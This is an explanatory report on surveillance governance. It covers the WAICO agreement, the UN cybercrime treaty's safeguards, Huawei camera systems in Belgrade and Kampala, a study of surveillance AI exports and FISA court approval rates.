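On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The RCC, a post-Soviet communications body, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan also signed. Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania and Georgia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). South Africa is also a founder, so the founders include democracies such as Brazil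 and South Africa as well as authoritarian states.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. China was the first of the 38 founding members at that time to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the agreement article by article. It takes effect after only three ratifications. A Council of all members then makes decisions by consensus or, failing that, by two thirds of those present and voting. At least two thirds of the members must attend. In an organisation of 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting, and 18 votes would carry a disputed decision if all 26 voted.

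The organisation's stated purposes include making AI safe, ethical and trustworthy, and its work is limited to civilian AI, which would not exclude a city police force's cameras. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help them build skills, align their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development and cooperate with other international bodies. None involves inspecting a member's systems or hearing complaints from people a member has watched.

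Magliveras thinks that the organisation could adopt binding rules without another treaty and that the UN would find it hard to ignore them. China has given prospective members a different impression. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, write that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some rules. But because the Council needs broad support to adopt rules and the organisation recruits members on this promise, the Council seems unlikely to start by restricting police surveillance.

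Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership, so joining is not evidence that a government restrains its police. A minister could still present membership as a commitment to trustworthy AI. The organisation is new, and it is too early to tell whether anyone would believe that claim.

### What partners say they gain

Foreign governments have other reasons to join. At the conference in July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). These places are useful, but few when shared among many countries. A plan published the same day also promises more high-quality data, easier access to computing power and support for open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation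 on AI* (2026). Wang attributes much of the demand for Chinese AI models to their low cost and to local developers' ability to download and adapt the most successful ones. A health ministry with a small budget could reasonably choose such a model without any interest in Chinese policing methods.

Governments also want a say in the rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, telling the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. It also reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution. Xinhua is state media and had reason to choose favourable quotations, but the grievance behind them is real, because the OECD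 invites other countries to adhere to a recommendation that its own members adopted. In WAICO's Council, Togo can vote on a standard before it is final.

It is unclear how much influence that vote will bring. Magliveras describes the organisation as a project that China alone has devised and so far carried out. Wang finds similar language about sovereignty and equal rights to AI in statements by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc. Wang argues that such documents make it normal for states to put their own authority above individual rights. But China belongs to both groups and helps draft their statements, so the similar language is weak evidence that its partners independently share its views.

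These partners mention development, technology and influence as attractions of joining, and none gave China's ethical principles or safety assessments as the reason. Principles about trustworthy AI may make membership easier to defend at home or at the UN, but the partners' statements suggest that they would have joined anyway.

### AI laws in Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general AI laws before they signed the WAICO agreement. President Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law in December. The most visible features of both laws come from Europe, which casts some doubt on the idea that China's partners import Chinese rules.

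Like the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, each law sorts AI systems by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. Kazakhstan also bans AI that manipulates people, scores them on their social behaviour or reads their emotions without consent, and these bans resemble items on the EU's list of prohibited practices. China regulates recommendation algorithms, chatbots and facial recognition through separate measures, so it had no general AI law of this type for either country to copy.

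The similarities to Chinese rules are looser. Vietnam's law, for instance, forbids people to use AI to spread forged content that seriously endangers national security or public order. China has comparable rules, but Vietnam is a one-party state that already punished online criticism, so it did not need China's example to adopt this one. Many democracies also worry about forged videos.

Deliberate copying usually leaves traces in a text, such as the same unusual phrase or the same list in the same order. Training programmes have dates and lists of participants, which can show that officials heard an idea shortly before they legislated. The American organisation Freedom House reported in 2018 that Vietnamese officials had attended training in China in April 2017, and that Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law the next year that closely mimicked China's. This is much better evidence of Chinese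 influence than anything in the AI law, though the Vietnamese government may have sought the training because it already wanted a law like China's.

Vietnam's AI law does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence, security or cryptography, and the EU's AI Act has a very similar exemption. The exemption could have a wider effect in Vietnam, where a single ministry, Public Security, runs both the ordinary police and the services that watch dissidents. An official there could classify a camera system as security work, and no independent court would be likely to overrule the decision.

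In Kazakhstan, as in Russia, the police and the security service carry out covert work under a separate law on operational-search activities. The ban on social scoring will therefore protect an activist only if it also binds officers acting under that law and someone can enforce it against them. A country can adopt a European text without Europe gaining influence over its police, just as a Chinese phrase can appear in a communiqué without changing any country's law.

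### The UN cybercrime treaty

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime started as a Russian proposal. The General Assembly voted to set up negotiations in December 2019, with the United States and the EU's members voting against. It adopted the text in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, lists Australia, Austria and Belgium as signatories, as well as Belarus and Algeria. The United States did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the treaty. The treaty takes effect after 40 states become parties, according to UNODC, the UN office on drugs and crime. Vietnam was only the third to ratify, in April 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN convention against cybercrime*.

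The treaty requires states to criminalise hacking, online fraud, child abuse images and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It also requires them to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", not only cybercrime. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that sharing evidence was many countries' main objective. The official text, reproduced by the Council of the European Union as *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), defines a serious crime as any offence with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. Konstantin Kotov, the Russian activist on Nikolay Glukhin's cardboard figure, faced up to five years for repeated peaceful protest, so his case would have met this definition.

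Article 24 contains the main limits on surveillance powers. Each state must ensure that these powers are subject to "conditions and safeguards provided for under its domestic law", as reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal. That law must protect human rights in line with the state's international obligations and incorporate the principle of proportionality. Under the next paragraph, the safeguards must include, "as appropriate" and in accordance with domestic law, judicial or other independent review, an effective remedy, stated grounds for using the powers, and limits on their scope and duration.

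A state whose law ignored proportionality altogether would breach the article. But each state applies the test itself, and the treaty gives individuals no court to complain to. The reference to international obligations also requires less of some states than of others. China, for example, has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty protecting privacy and free assembly.

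Russia's wiretap rules show how little Article 24 might change, because Russia could claim that they already contain almost every safeguard the article lists. The European Court of Human Rights exposed the rules' weakness in *Zakharov* by examining how they worked in practice. Article 24 provides for no comparable examination, although the parties will meet to review how states implement the treaty.

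The Budapest Convention of 2001, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe drew up with the United States and other democracies, had already relied on domestic law in nearly the same sentence, so Russia did not invent the approach. The convention's version also names the human rights treaties that a state must respect and requires "adequate" protection. Most of its parties are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights. In countries outside that court's jurisdiction, the safeguards depend much more on the government's good faith.

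Before the final session, the UN's human rights office urged negotiators to name the relevant human rights treaties and add a general safeguards clause. In edits to a 2023 draft published by UNODC, it also proposed that the preamble "stress" the right to privacy, but the adopted text only "acknowledges" it. The negotiators did include a general clause, Article 6, under which nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of freedoms such as expression and peaceful assembly.

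Iran called for votes to delete the sentence in Article 6 and other protections, and lost them all. Russia, India, Sudan and Venezuela were among the states that supported deleting the Article 6 sentence, according to Wikipedia's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Their support for deleting it suggests they thought it would have some effect. They may have feared that other states would cite it when refusing to hand over evidence.

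### Asking another country for a protester's emails

Suppose a state whose courts obey the government punishes repeated unauthorised protest with up to five years in prison. Its police want the emails of a woman who organised three marches, and the company that stores them is in another country. Both countries have ratified the treaty.

The police first ask the other country to have the company preserve the account, so that she cannot delete it. At home, a duty judge signs an order for the contents. The order includes a sentence saying that he has considered proportionality, as the law requires. The justice ministry then sends the other country a formal request that describes the offence, the facts and the data it wants, and asks for confidentiality.

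An official in the receiving country now has to decide under that country's own law. If the requesting state honestly describes a peaceful march, refusal should be easy. The treaty lets a state decline when the conduct is not a crime under its own law, when helping would harm its essential interests, or when it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish someone for her political opinions. The company's country may also require one of its own judges to approve the disclosure, and Article 24 applies to the measures taken there as well.

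However, the police may call the case a fraud investigation, because the organiser collected donations for loudspeakers. Fraud is a crime in both countries, the amount and the bank account are real, and a judge has approved the order. To suspect a political motive, the receiving official would have to recognise her name or know how that country treats protesters, and may have hundreds of other requests waiting. The foreign judge's approval was no real check on the police, but it could reassure an official who has no way of knowing that.

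If the company is in a country whose government also punishes protest, even an honest request may succeed. The treaty's refusal clause allows that government to refuse but does not require it to. The woman may learn of the request only when prosecutors produce her emails in court.

Wikipedia's article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* summarises critics' objections to letting governments with poor records decide how to protect rights. Digital rights groups such as EFF add that the four-year threshold lets governments seek evidence about conduct that should not be a crime.

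Supporters reply that the power to refuse makes the treaty safe for democracies to join. They also point out that the older UN treaties on organised crime and corruption have no general human rights clause like Article 6. Police need evidence from abroad to find people who share child abuse images or steal savings, and without a treaty they may wait months for it or never receive it. Two authoritarian governments that want to exchange information about their opponents can already do so through a bilateral agreement.

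The reply is fairly convincing when the request is honest and the country receiving it has careful officials and independent courts. It is much less convincing when that country does not want to refuse, or when the prosecutors making the request have disguised the nature of the case. States could have reduced the danger by making refusal compulsory in political cases, or by requiring independent review of every request for the contents of messages. The treaty had only three parties in April 2026, so there is no record yet of how often states refuse requests under it, or whether a judge's order from a weak court persuades them to comply.

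### A security exemption written by democracies

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes much further on rights than the OECD or Chinese texts. States that ratify it must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people affected by AI access to remedies and provide for effective oversight. These duties would cover police use of facial recognition against ordinary crime.

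Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. Under the same article, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Such activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions, but the convention's own requirements on risk assessment, remedies and oversight do not apply to them. Civil society groups campaigned against the exemption during the negotiations.

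The convention does not define national security interests, so each government first decides for itself what counts. Hungary under Orbán could have classified its use of Pegasus spyware against journalists as a national security matter. The exemption for these interests is narrower than the gaps in China's texts because the convention still covers ordinary policing. It is wider than the exemption in the EU's Act in one respect, because a system does not have to serve security exclusively to qualify.

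In the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the European Court of Human Rights can examine what the convention leaves out. The court has no general exemption for national security, and in 2021 it ruled against British and Swedish intelligence agencies. The United States and Israel have also signed the convention but are not subject to the court, so their compliance with human rights law in security work would depend almost entirely on their own institutions.

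China did not sign the convention, which Wang treats as a sign that its conduct does not match its talk of fair and inclusive AI. The democracies that signed have been slow to ratify it. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU conclude the convention (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025), but according to Magliveras no state had ratified it by August 2026. Georgia signed the convention in September 2024 and the WAICO agreement in July 2026. If Magliveras is right, neither signature had yet obliged it to change how its police use AI.

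## Exported camera systems in Belgrade and Kampala

Serbia and Uganda both bought camera networks from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, and both have general data protection laws that borrow from European ones. Serbia wants to join the EU, and the law it passed in 2018 closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Uganda's law is shorter and leaves more to the government. When the cameras went up, Serbia was a hybrid regime under President Aleksandar Vučić. Uganda also holds elections, but Yoweri Museveni has ruled since 1986 and his security forces regularly break up opposition rallies, so it is closer to an authoritarian state.

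### The assessment Serbia's interior ministry had to write

The Serbian interior ministry signed a street security contract with Huawei in about 2016, according to Euronews. The price was unknown, though critics estimated it at tens of millions of euros. In 2019 the ministry began installing a planned network of thousands of cameras in Belgrade, with software that could recognise faces.

Article 54 of the new data protection law requires an impact assessment before any data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights organisation, asked the ministry for its assessment. According to GISWatch, a civil society survey of internet policy, the ministry replied that the law did not apply yet. The law began to apply in August 2019, and the ministry then submitted an assessment to the independent data protection commissioner.

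SHARE and two other Serbian organisations published an analysis of the ministry's assessment that November. According to SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*, the ministry had not followed the method and structure the law prescribes, had overestimated the effect on crime by citing research selectively, and had not shown that face recognition was necessary for public safety or proportionate to the risks. The commissioner also concluded that the assessment did not comply with the law.

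The finding on necessity was the most damaging because the ministry could not fix the problem by reformatting the document. To show that Belgrade needed face recognition, it would have had to explain which crimes the police could not solve with ordinary cameras, and why searching the faces of everyone in the street was an acceptable way to solve them.

A cybersecurity expert who campaigned against the system told Euronews that the ministry later submitted another assessment, which the commissioner also rejected as not comprehensive enough. The expert had used both documents to draw a diagram of how the system worked. So the assessments, though poor, gave outsiders technical information that the ministry had been reluctant to release.

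By early 2021 the police appeared to be using the cameras mainly for ordinary video surveillance, although the biometric functions "could be activated with the turn of a switch", according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade*. The paper says public pressure and the commissioner's opinion "seem to have stalled" the technology. Technical problems could also have played a part.

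### Two withdrawn police bills

In 2021 Serbia's interior ministry published a draft Law on Internal Affairs that would have legalised biometric surveillance in public places. The interior minister, Aleksandar Vulin, withdrew it on 23 September, according to EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure*.

A week later the ministry invited its critics to the first of seven meetings, which SHARE Foundation's *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* lists by date. Three dealt with a new impact assessment, which the ministry drafted in May 2022 and revised that November. The ministry accepted some of SHARE's comments but did not answer others, which SHARE considered essential. SHARE maintained that the commissioner had to approve an assessment before a law could even be considered.

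The ministry nevertheless published a second bill in December 2022. According to Amnesty International (2023), Article 44 would have let the authorities capture and automatically analyse people's biometric data in public spaces, identify them at a distance, and tap into private camera owners' video feeds. The government withdrew this bill too, on 26 December, and promised "broad consultations", according to SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*.

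The impact assessment deserves only part of the credit. The bill would also have increased police powers and political influence over the police, as Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023) explains, and many people objected to it for those reasons. But the commissioner's opinion helped the campaigners in a way their own analysis could not, because it let them tell journalists and foreign governments that a Serbian state body had found the ministry in breach of Serbian law.

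The assessments did not legitimise the cameras with these audiences. If the ministry hoped a thin document would satisfy the law, the plan backfired, because an independent official read it and published his conclusion. According to Biometric Update's *Serbia lobbying western support to carry on with smart city biometrics project*, Serbia also sought Western backing for the project while it faced criticism at home.

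### Buying the software without a law

The campaign stopped the police from getting legal authority for face recognition, but the state still bought the equipment. Authorities continued to install cameras after the second bill failed, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*, which summarises a report by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN). In another investigation, described in Vreme's *BIRN pazi mreža masovnog nadzora snimaju te biometrijske kamere*, BIRN found that cameras on 200 buses in Novi Sad send recordings to software that can recognise faces and store up to a million profiles. Experts told the journalists that Serbian law does not allow this.

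It is less clear whether police have used face recognition on protesters. In 2022 RFE/RL examined dozens of fines that protesters had received by post. According to the notices, police had identified people from video, and some recipients said officers had never checked their identity at the protest. In Moscow, similar gaps in police files were a sign of face recognition. But officers can also recognise well-known activists by eye, and RFE/RL found no case in which software had identified a protester. The ministry denied using any face recognition software, and the commissioner concluded after an inspection that the ministry had not used it at the protests.

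The denial has looked weaker since June 2026, when The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026) reported that the ministry had installed two face recognition programs, NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC and FindFace from Russia's NtechLab. The report relies on one anonymous source in the ministry, and the ministry did not comment. Some older evidence supports it. The ministry's 2019 procurement plan listed an NEC system, researchers found a FindFace server in Serbia the same year, and an NtechLab founder named Serbia as a market in 2020. None of this proves that the inspection was wrong, since police can own software without having used it at a particular demonstration.

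The latest draft police law does not mention biometric technology, which is a mixed result for the campaigners. The police gain no new permission, but opponents have no article to challenge, and the draft lacks the warrants, logs and deletion rules that a statute might have imposed. SHARE opposes any biometric surveillance of public spaces, so it would not have accepted permission in exchange for those safeguards. Its position makes sense if the commissioner can stop the police from using the technology without permission. If he can't, the police have the software and none of those limits on its use.

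### Kampala's cameras and a law that came afterwards

According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University, Uganda contracted Huawei in 2018 to install cameras in all major cities and along highways. Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019) reports that police put the price at $126 million and promised that the system would reduce violent crime. That price exceeded the combined 2020 budgets of the ministries responsible for information technology and science, which were $108 million, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The article also describes the contract as classified.

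In August 2019, Kampala's camera system was about 85 per cent installed, and police admitted they were already using face recognition, according to BusinessDay. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* reports that the system had 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators by late 2020.

Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act took effect in May 2019, after the government had signed the contract and while the cameras were going up. It requires people's consent before anyone collects or processes their personal data. It also lets them ask what data an organisation holds, complain to a regulator and claim compensation in court. The act gives extra protection to data about political opinions.

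The consent rule has a wide security exemption, which covers processing necessary for national security, for a public body's proper performance of its duties, or for preventing, detecting or investigating an offence "or breach of law". A police officer who searches for a face in a crowd can rely on any of these. The act makes similar exceptions to its limit on how long data may be kept. The police must still keep data accurate and secure, but the exceptions cover the decisions that matter most to someone at a rally, namely whether the police may search for him and when they must delete the result.

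The regulator, the Personal Data Protection Office, started work in 2021. It belongs to the National Information Technology Authority, a government agency that helps build and run the state's computer systems. An official there who challenged a police project would be challenging part of the government that the agency serves. Regulations issued in March 2021 were the first to require impact assessments for risky processing, but they came too late to affect the purchase.

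Rights groups say that the police have used Huawei camera footage since 2019 to monitor rallies by Museveni's opponents. The accusations grew in November 2020, when security forces killed dozens of people during protests over the arrest of the opposition candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, the musician known as Bobi Wine. The police have admitted that they had face recognition, which makes the accusations plausible. But no public record connects a particular camera match to a particular arrest, and the secrecy of the system makes such a record hard to obtain.

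People sometimes confuse these accusations with the findings of a separate Wall Street Journal investigation. BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019) summarises the newspaper's finding that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officials break into Kyagulanyi's encrypted messages, after which police stopped a concert and arrested him and dozens of supporters. Huawei denied it. If the newspaper was right, Huawei staff helped spy on an opposition politician, but through his phone rather than the street cameras.

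### What a citizen could do in each country

Suppose the police use camera footage to identify a student at a demonstration and fine her. In Belgrade, she could go to a commissioner whose office had already published an opinion against the cameras and inspected the ministry. In Kampala, she could complain to an office inside the government, under an act that lets police search without consent.

The Serbian commissioner is also limited in what he can do. After someone leaked airport camera footage of the protest activist Nikola Ristić, the commissioner found that Belgrade's airport had given border police, customs and the intelligence agency BIA access to its cameras without the agreements the law requires. *How a Protest Activist Exposed Serbia's Airport Surveillance Free-for-All* (Zukas, 2026), an article for a VPN company, reports that in May 2025 he ordered the airport to sign such agreements.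 But he could not find out who had leaked the footage, because an "unlimited number of people" could see it.

Serbia also belongs to the Council of Europe, so the student could take her case to the European Court of Human Rights if Serbian courts failed her. Under *Zakharov*, she might not have to prove that the police had searched for her face. Uganda has joined the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights but has not agreed to let individuals sue there directly.

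Ugandans have some legal options that Serbians lack. The Ugandan constitution lets any organisation sue over a violation of another person's rights, whereas a Serbian constitutional complaint has to come from the person affected or someone she has authorised. The difference matters when protesters are afraid to sue in their own names. A Ugandan can also go to the East African Court of Justice without first trying every court at home, although she has to file within two months.

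Ugandan courts do not always side with the government either. In January 2021 the High Court ordered soldiers and police to leave Kyagulanyi's home, where they had confined him after the election. Anyone could see those soldiers, but the student in Kampala would have as much trouble proving a camera search as protesters in Moscow did, and no independent inspector would check for one on her behalf.

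Fear also affects who complains. Before the 2026 election, Amnesty International reported that Ugandan authorities were arresting and ill-treating opposition supporters, and that police had fired tear gas at one of Kyagulanyi's rallies. Someone who has experienced this may not want to give a government office her name and address. Serbian activists also face risks. SHARE confirmed in 2026 that at least fourteen people, including student activists and a member of parliament, had been targeted with spyware since the start of the year.

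### 1,636 sales of surveillance AI

Two cities cannot show what usually happens when a government buys such a system. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest set of evidence on the question in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They first confirmed 313 deals using 1,300 sources cited in a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They then searched company websites and the news for more, using software to pick out possible deals and research assistants to check them. This gave them 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with exporters in 36 countries and importers in 136.

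China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215. The price is known for only about one deal in twenty. The median known price for Chinese deals was $22.5 million, and Kampala's system cost more than five times that, at $126 million. The list relies largely on what companies and journalists make public, so it misses deals that both sides kept secret.

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI from China, relative to trade in sixteen categories of other advanced goods. For American exports, the difference was close to zero. They compared surveillance AI with other goods because China might simply sell more of everything to authoritarian governments. They also took account of distance and the size of each economy.

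Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when unrest rose. When unrest increased by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, the chance of a purchase that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. There was no similar rise before the unrest, or in purchases from the United States. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, though, and "unrest" here includes events such as threats and expressions of disapproval as well as protests.

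The study classifies countries by their score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, and counts a score of 7 or more as a mature democracy. Serbia scored 8 in the years before Belgrade got its cameras, so the findings about weak democracies and autocracies apply to Uganda but not to Serbia. Many people who follow Serbian politics would object to calling the country a mature democracy, which is a good reason not to read the categories too literally.

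### Worse elections after the purchase

Beraja and colleagues then examined whether elections became less fair, peaceful and credible in countries that bought surveillance AI during unrest. They combined measures such as harassment of the opposition and media bias into one index and compared its average around 2006 with that around 2019. The table shows the change in the index associated with a one standard deviation increase in surveillance AI imports in years of high unrest, before any controls.

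| Importers | Supplier | Change in index | Standard error | Countries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | China | −0.556 | 0.209 | 46 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | United States | −0.671 | 0.360 | 46 |
| Mature democracies | China | +0.091 | 0.026 | 45 |

The declines are large, since the index typically varies by about 0.6 among autocracies and weak democracies. The American figure is bigger than the Chinese one but much less certain. Its margin of error just includes zero, so it does not show that American systems accompany a worse decline. The small improvement in mature democracies disappears once the researchers control for other factors.

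None of this shows that the cameras damaged the elections. A president who has just survived a month of protests might buy cameras, ban his strongest rival and close two radio stations in the same year. The next election would be much less fair, and this would correlate with the camera purchase even if the cameras were still in a warehouse. The same governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, which fits this explanation. In a 2024 article about the research, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman describe the imports and the decline as "the joint outcome of a regime's pursuit of greater political control".

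Controlling for total trade or national income does not solve the problem, because neither measures what the president intends. A convincing test would compare governments that got cameras for reasons unrelated to their plans with similar governments that got none. For instance, a lender might have had money left in one year but not the next.

The study also found that, of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount during unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. This gap of four countries could easily reflect which rulers were already determined to stay, rather than an effect of the imports. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) question the wider assumption that AI helps autocracies more than democracies.

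The similar American figure, uncertain as it is, suggests that the buyer's aims may matter more than the seller's nationality. The study does not separate importers that had a data protection law from those that didn't, so it does not test whether such a law makes a difference.

### What suppliers and lenders relied on

If written safeguards help governments obtain surveillance technology, we would expect a supplier or lender to have treated local law as a reason to go ahead at some point. Huawei is unlikely to have done so in its original decisions, because it agreed to supply Kampala before Uganda's act was in force and Belgrade before Serbia passed its current law, although Serbia had an older data protection law from 2008. The laws could still have reassured the company later, when it expanded or maintained the systems. Only internal documents could show whether they did, and the Ugandan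 contract is classified.

Huawei promoted the Belgrade project on its website with a case study about solving crime, and the page disappeared after SHARE and other activists drew attention to it. Serbian and Ugandan police also defended the cameras as a way to reduce crime. A supplier can make that argument even in a country with no privacy law.

Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 American firms in their data had published limits on their sales. IBM's policy depends on the buyer's type of regime, Microsoft's rules out sales to police departments, and Google's rules out sales to any government. As described, none of these policies lets a government qualify by passing a data protection law.

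The Israeli company Cellebrite, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, came closer to using a customer's legal safeguards as reassurance. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite equipment to unlock the phones of activists and journalists and then install spyware. Cellebrite replied that it licensed its products only for lawful use, with a warrant or the owner's consent. Two months later, although Serbian law had not changed, it stopped the customers concerned from using its products. Cellebrite had been able to answer critics by citing the warrant requirement until Amnesty produced forensic evidence from the phones.

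Serbia's other suppliers came from several countries. Eurasia Review's *Social Controls*, an opinion article, cites findings by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab that BIA used Pegasus, the Israeli spyware that Hungary bought, and Cytrox's Predator. The ministry also sought forensic software with face recognition from the Swedish firm Griffeye. Serbia's data protection commissioner said that using it would break the law, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan*. Local law therefore gave Griffeye a public reason to hesitate, but The Geopost reports that the ministry bought the software anyway.

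Exporting governments can also refuse. Under EU rules, member states are supposed to consider the risk of repression before they license exports of surveillance equipment. Krstić's *Veoma zabrinjavajuće* reports that Human Rights Watch found Bulgaria had licensed such exports to Serbia and other countries with a documented record of spying on government critics. By then, the European Court of Human Rights had twice ruled against Bulgaria's own surveillance law.

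Lenders have had commercial reasons to approve surveillance projects. A report on eleven African countries, summarised by the law firm CMS, found that Chinese banks financed much of the spending on public surveillance through cheap loans tied to equipment from suppliers such as Huawei, Hikvision and ZTE. These loans secure orders for Chinese manufacturers whatever the borrower's privacy laws. But they may not explain which governments buy the equipment. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and that accounting for aid barely changed the preference for it among autocracies and weak democracies.

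## Reviewers who rarely refuse: American warrants, police search logs and Israeli targeting

Cellebrite defended its Serbian sales partly by citing a warrant requirement. A warrant's protection depends on who reviews the request, and reviewers in democracies seldom refuse either. A secret American court approves almost every request to spy on someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. American police search a national network of number plate cameras after typing a reason that nobody has to approve. An Israeli intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person a computer system had marked as a target in Gaza.

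### Two approval rates for one court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. The judges, who also serve on ordinary federal courts, meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. To get the court's approval to tap someone's phone or search a home, the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

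The figures below cover requests for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The 2024 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and the 2025 figures come from a Justice Department letter to Congress (2026).

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applications received | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Granted with changes | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
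| Refused in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Refused in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

One application from 2024 was still pending at the end of that year.

The Justice Department's second count for 2025 lists 254 applications. The court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, eight of them with changes. Depending on the count, a critic could truthfully say that the court approved 100 per cent of requests for electronic surveillance, and a defender could say that it granted only 61 per cent of applications as proposed.

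The two counts differ because the courts count a draft the government abandons as a refusal, while the department counts only final versions. The government must send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court indicates that it would refuse the draft, the government can change or abandon it. In 2025 the totals differed by three, which is also the number of full refusals. This suggests that the government abandoned all three before filing a final version.

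Even the fuller count misses some of the court's influence. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts records a change when a judge shortens the surveillance, redefines the target, adds a reporting duty or tightens the rules on what agencies may keep, but not when a judge's questions lead the government to add facts to its application without changing the proposed order. On the other hand, the statistics count a new reporting duty the same as a shorter tap, which helps the target much more.

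### Weak requests that never reach the judge

The court fully or partly approved 98.8 per cent of applications in 2025, which is within the range of the Russian courts' figures. This does not mean that the two systems work alike.

Suppose detectives in one country consider requesting 1,000 wiretaps in a year, 300 of them on weak grounds. Their lawyers know that the judge reads everything, so they stop 290 of the weak requests. The judge refuses the remaining ten and approves 700 out of 710, or 98.6 per cent. In another country, detectives with the same mix of requests send all 1,000 to a judge who checks only for a signature and refuses 14 unsigned forms. He also approves 98.6 per cent, including nearly all of the 300 weak ones.

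Approval statistics cannot show how many weak requests get through, which an outsider needs to know to tell these judges apart. Changes to orders are somewhat better evidence, since a judge who alters nearly a third of them has probably read them. A refusal on substance is better still. According to ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, the court refused a government request concerning drug trafficking in February 2025 and approved a new version in April. The request came under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. For this programme, the court approves whole categories of intelligence and the rules for handling them, so refusing a category is hard to explain as a correction of paperwork.

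The court can also appoint an independent lawyer to argue before it, and must normally do so when a case raises a new or significant question of law. It made seven such appointments in 2024, involving five people. These lawyers provide an opposing view where the law is uncertain, but most applications depend on facts, and nobody normally speaks for the target in those cases.

Some surveillance never comes before the court. Without a judge's approval, the FBI can send a company or bank a national security letter demanding customer records, though not the contents of messages. The three groups of these requests that the Justice Department reports for 2025 total 29,203. The court received 257 applications for surveillance and searches that year, so even perfect review of them would not cover most of the FBI's demands for records.

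### Seventeen errors in four applications

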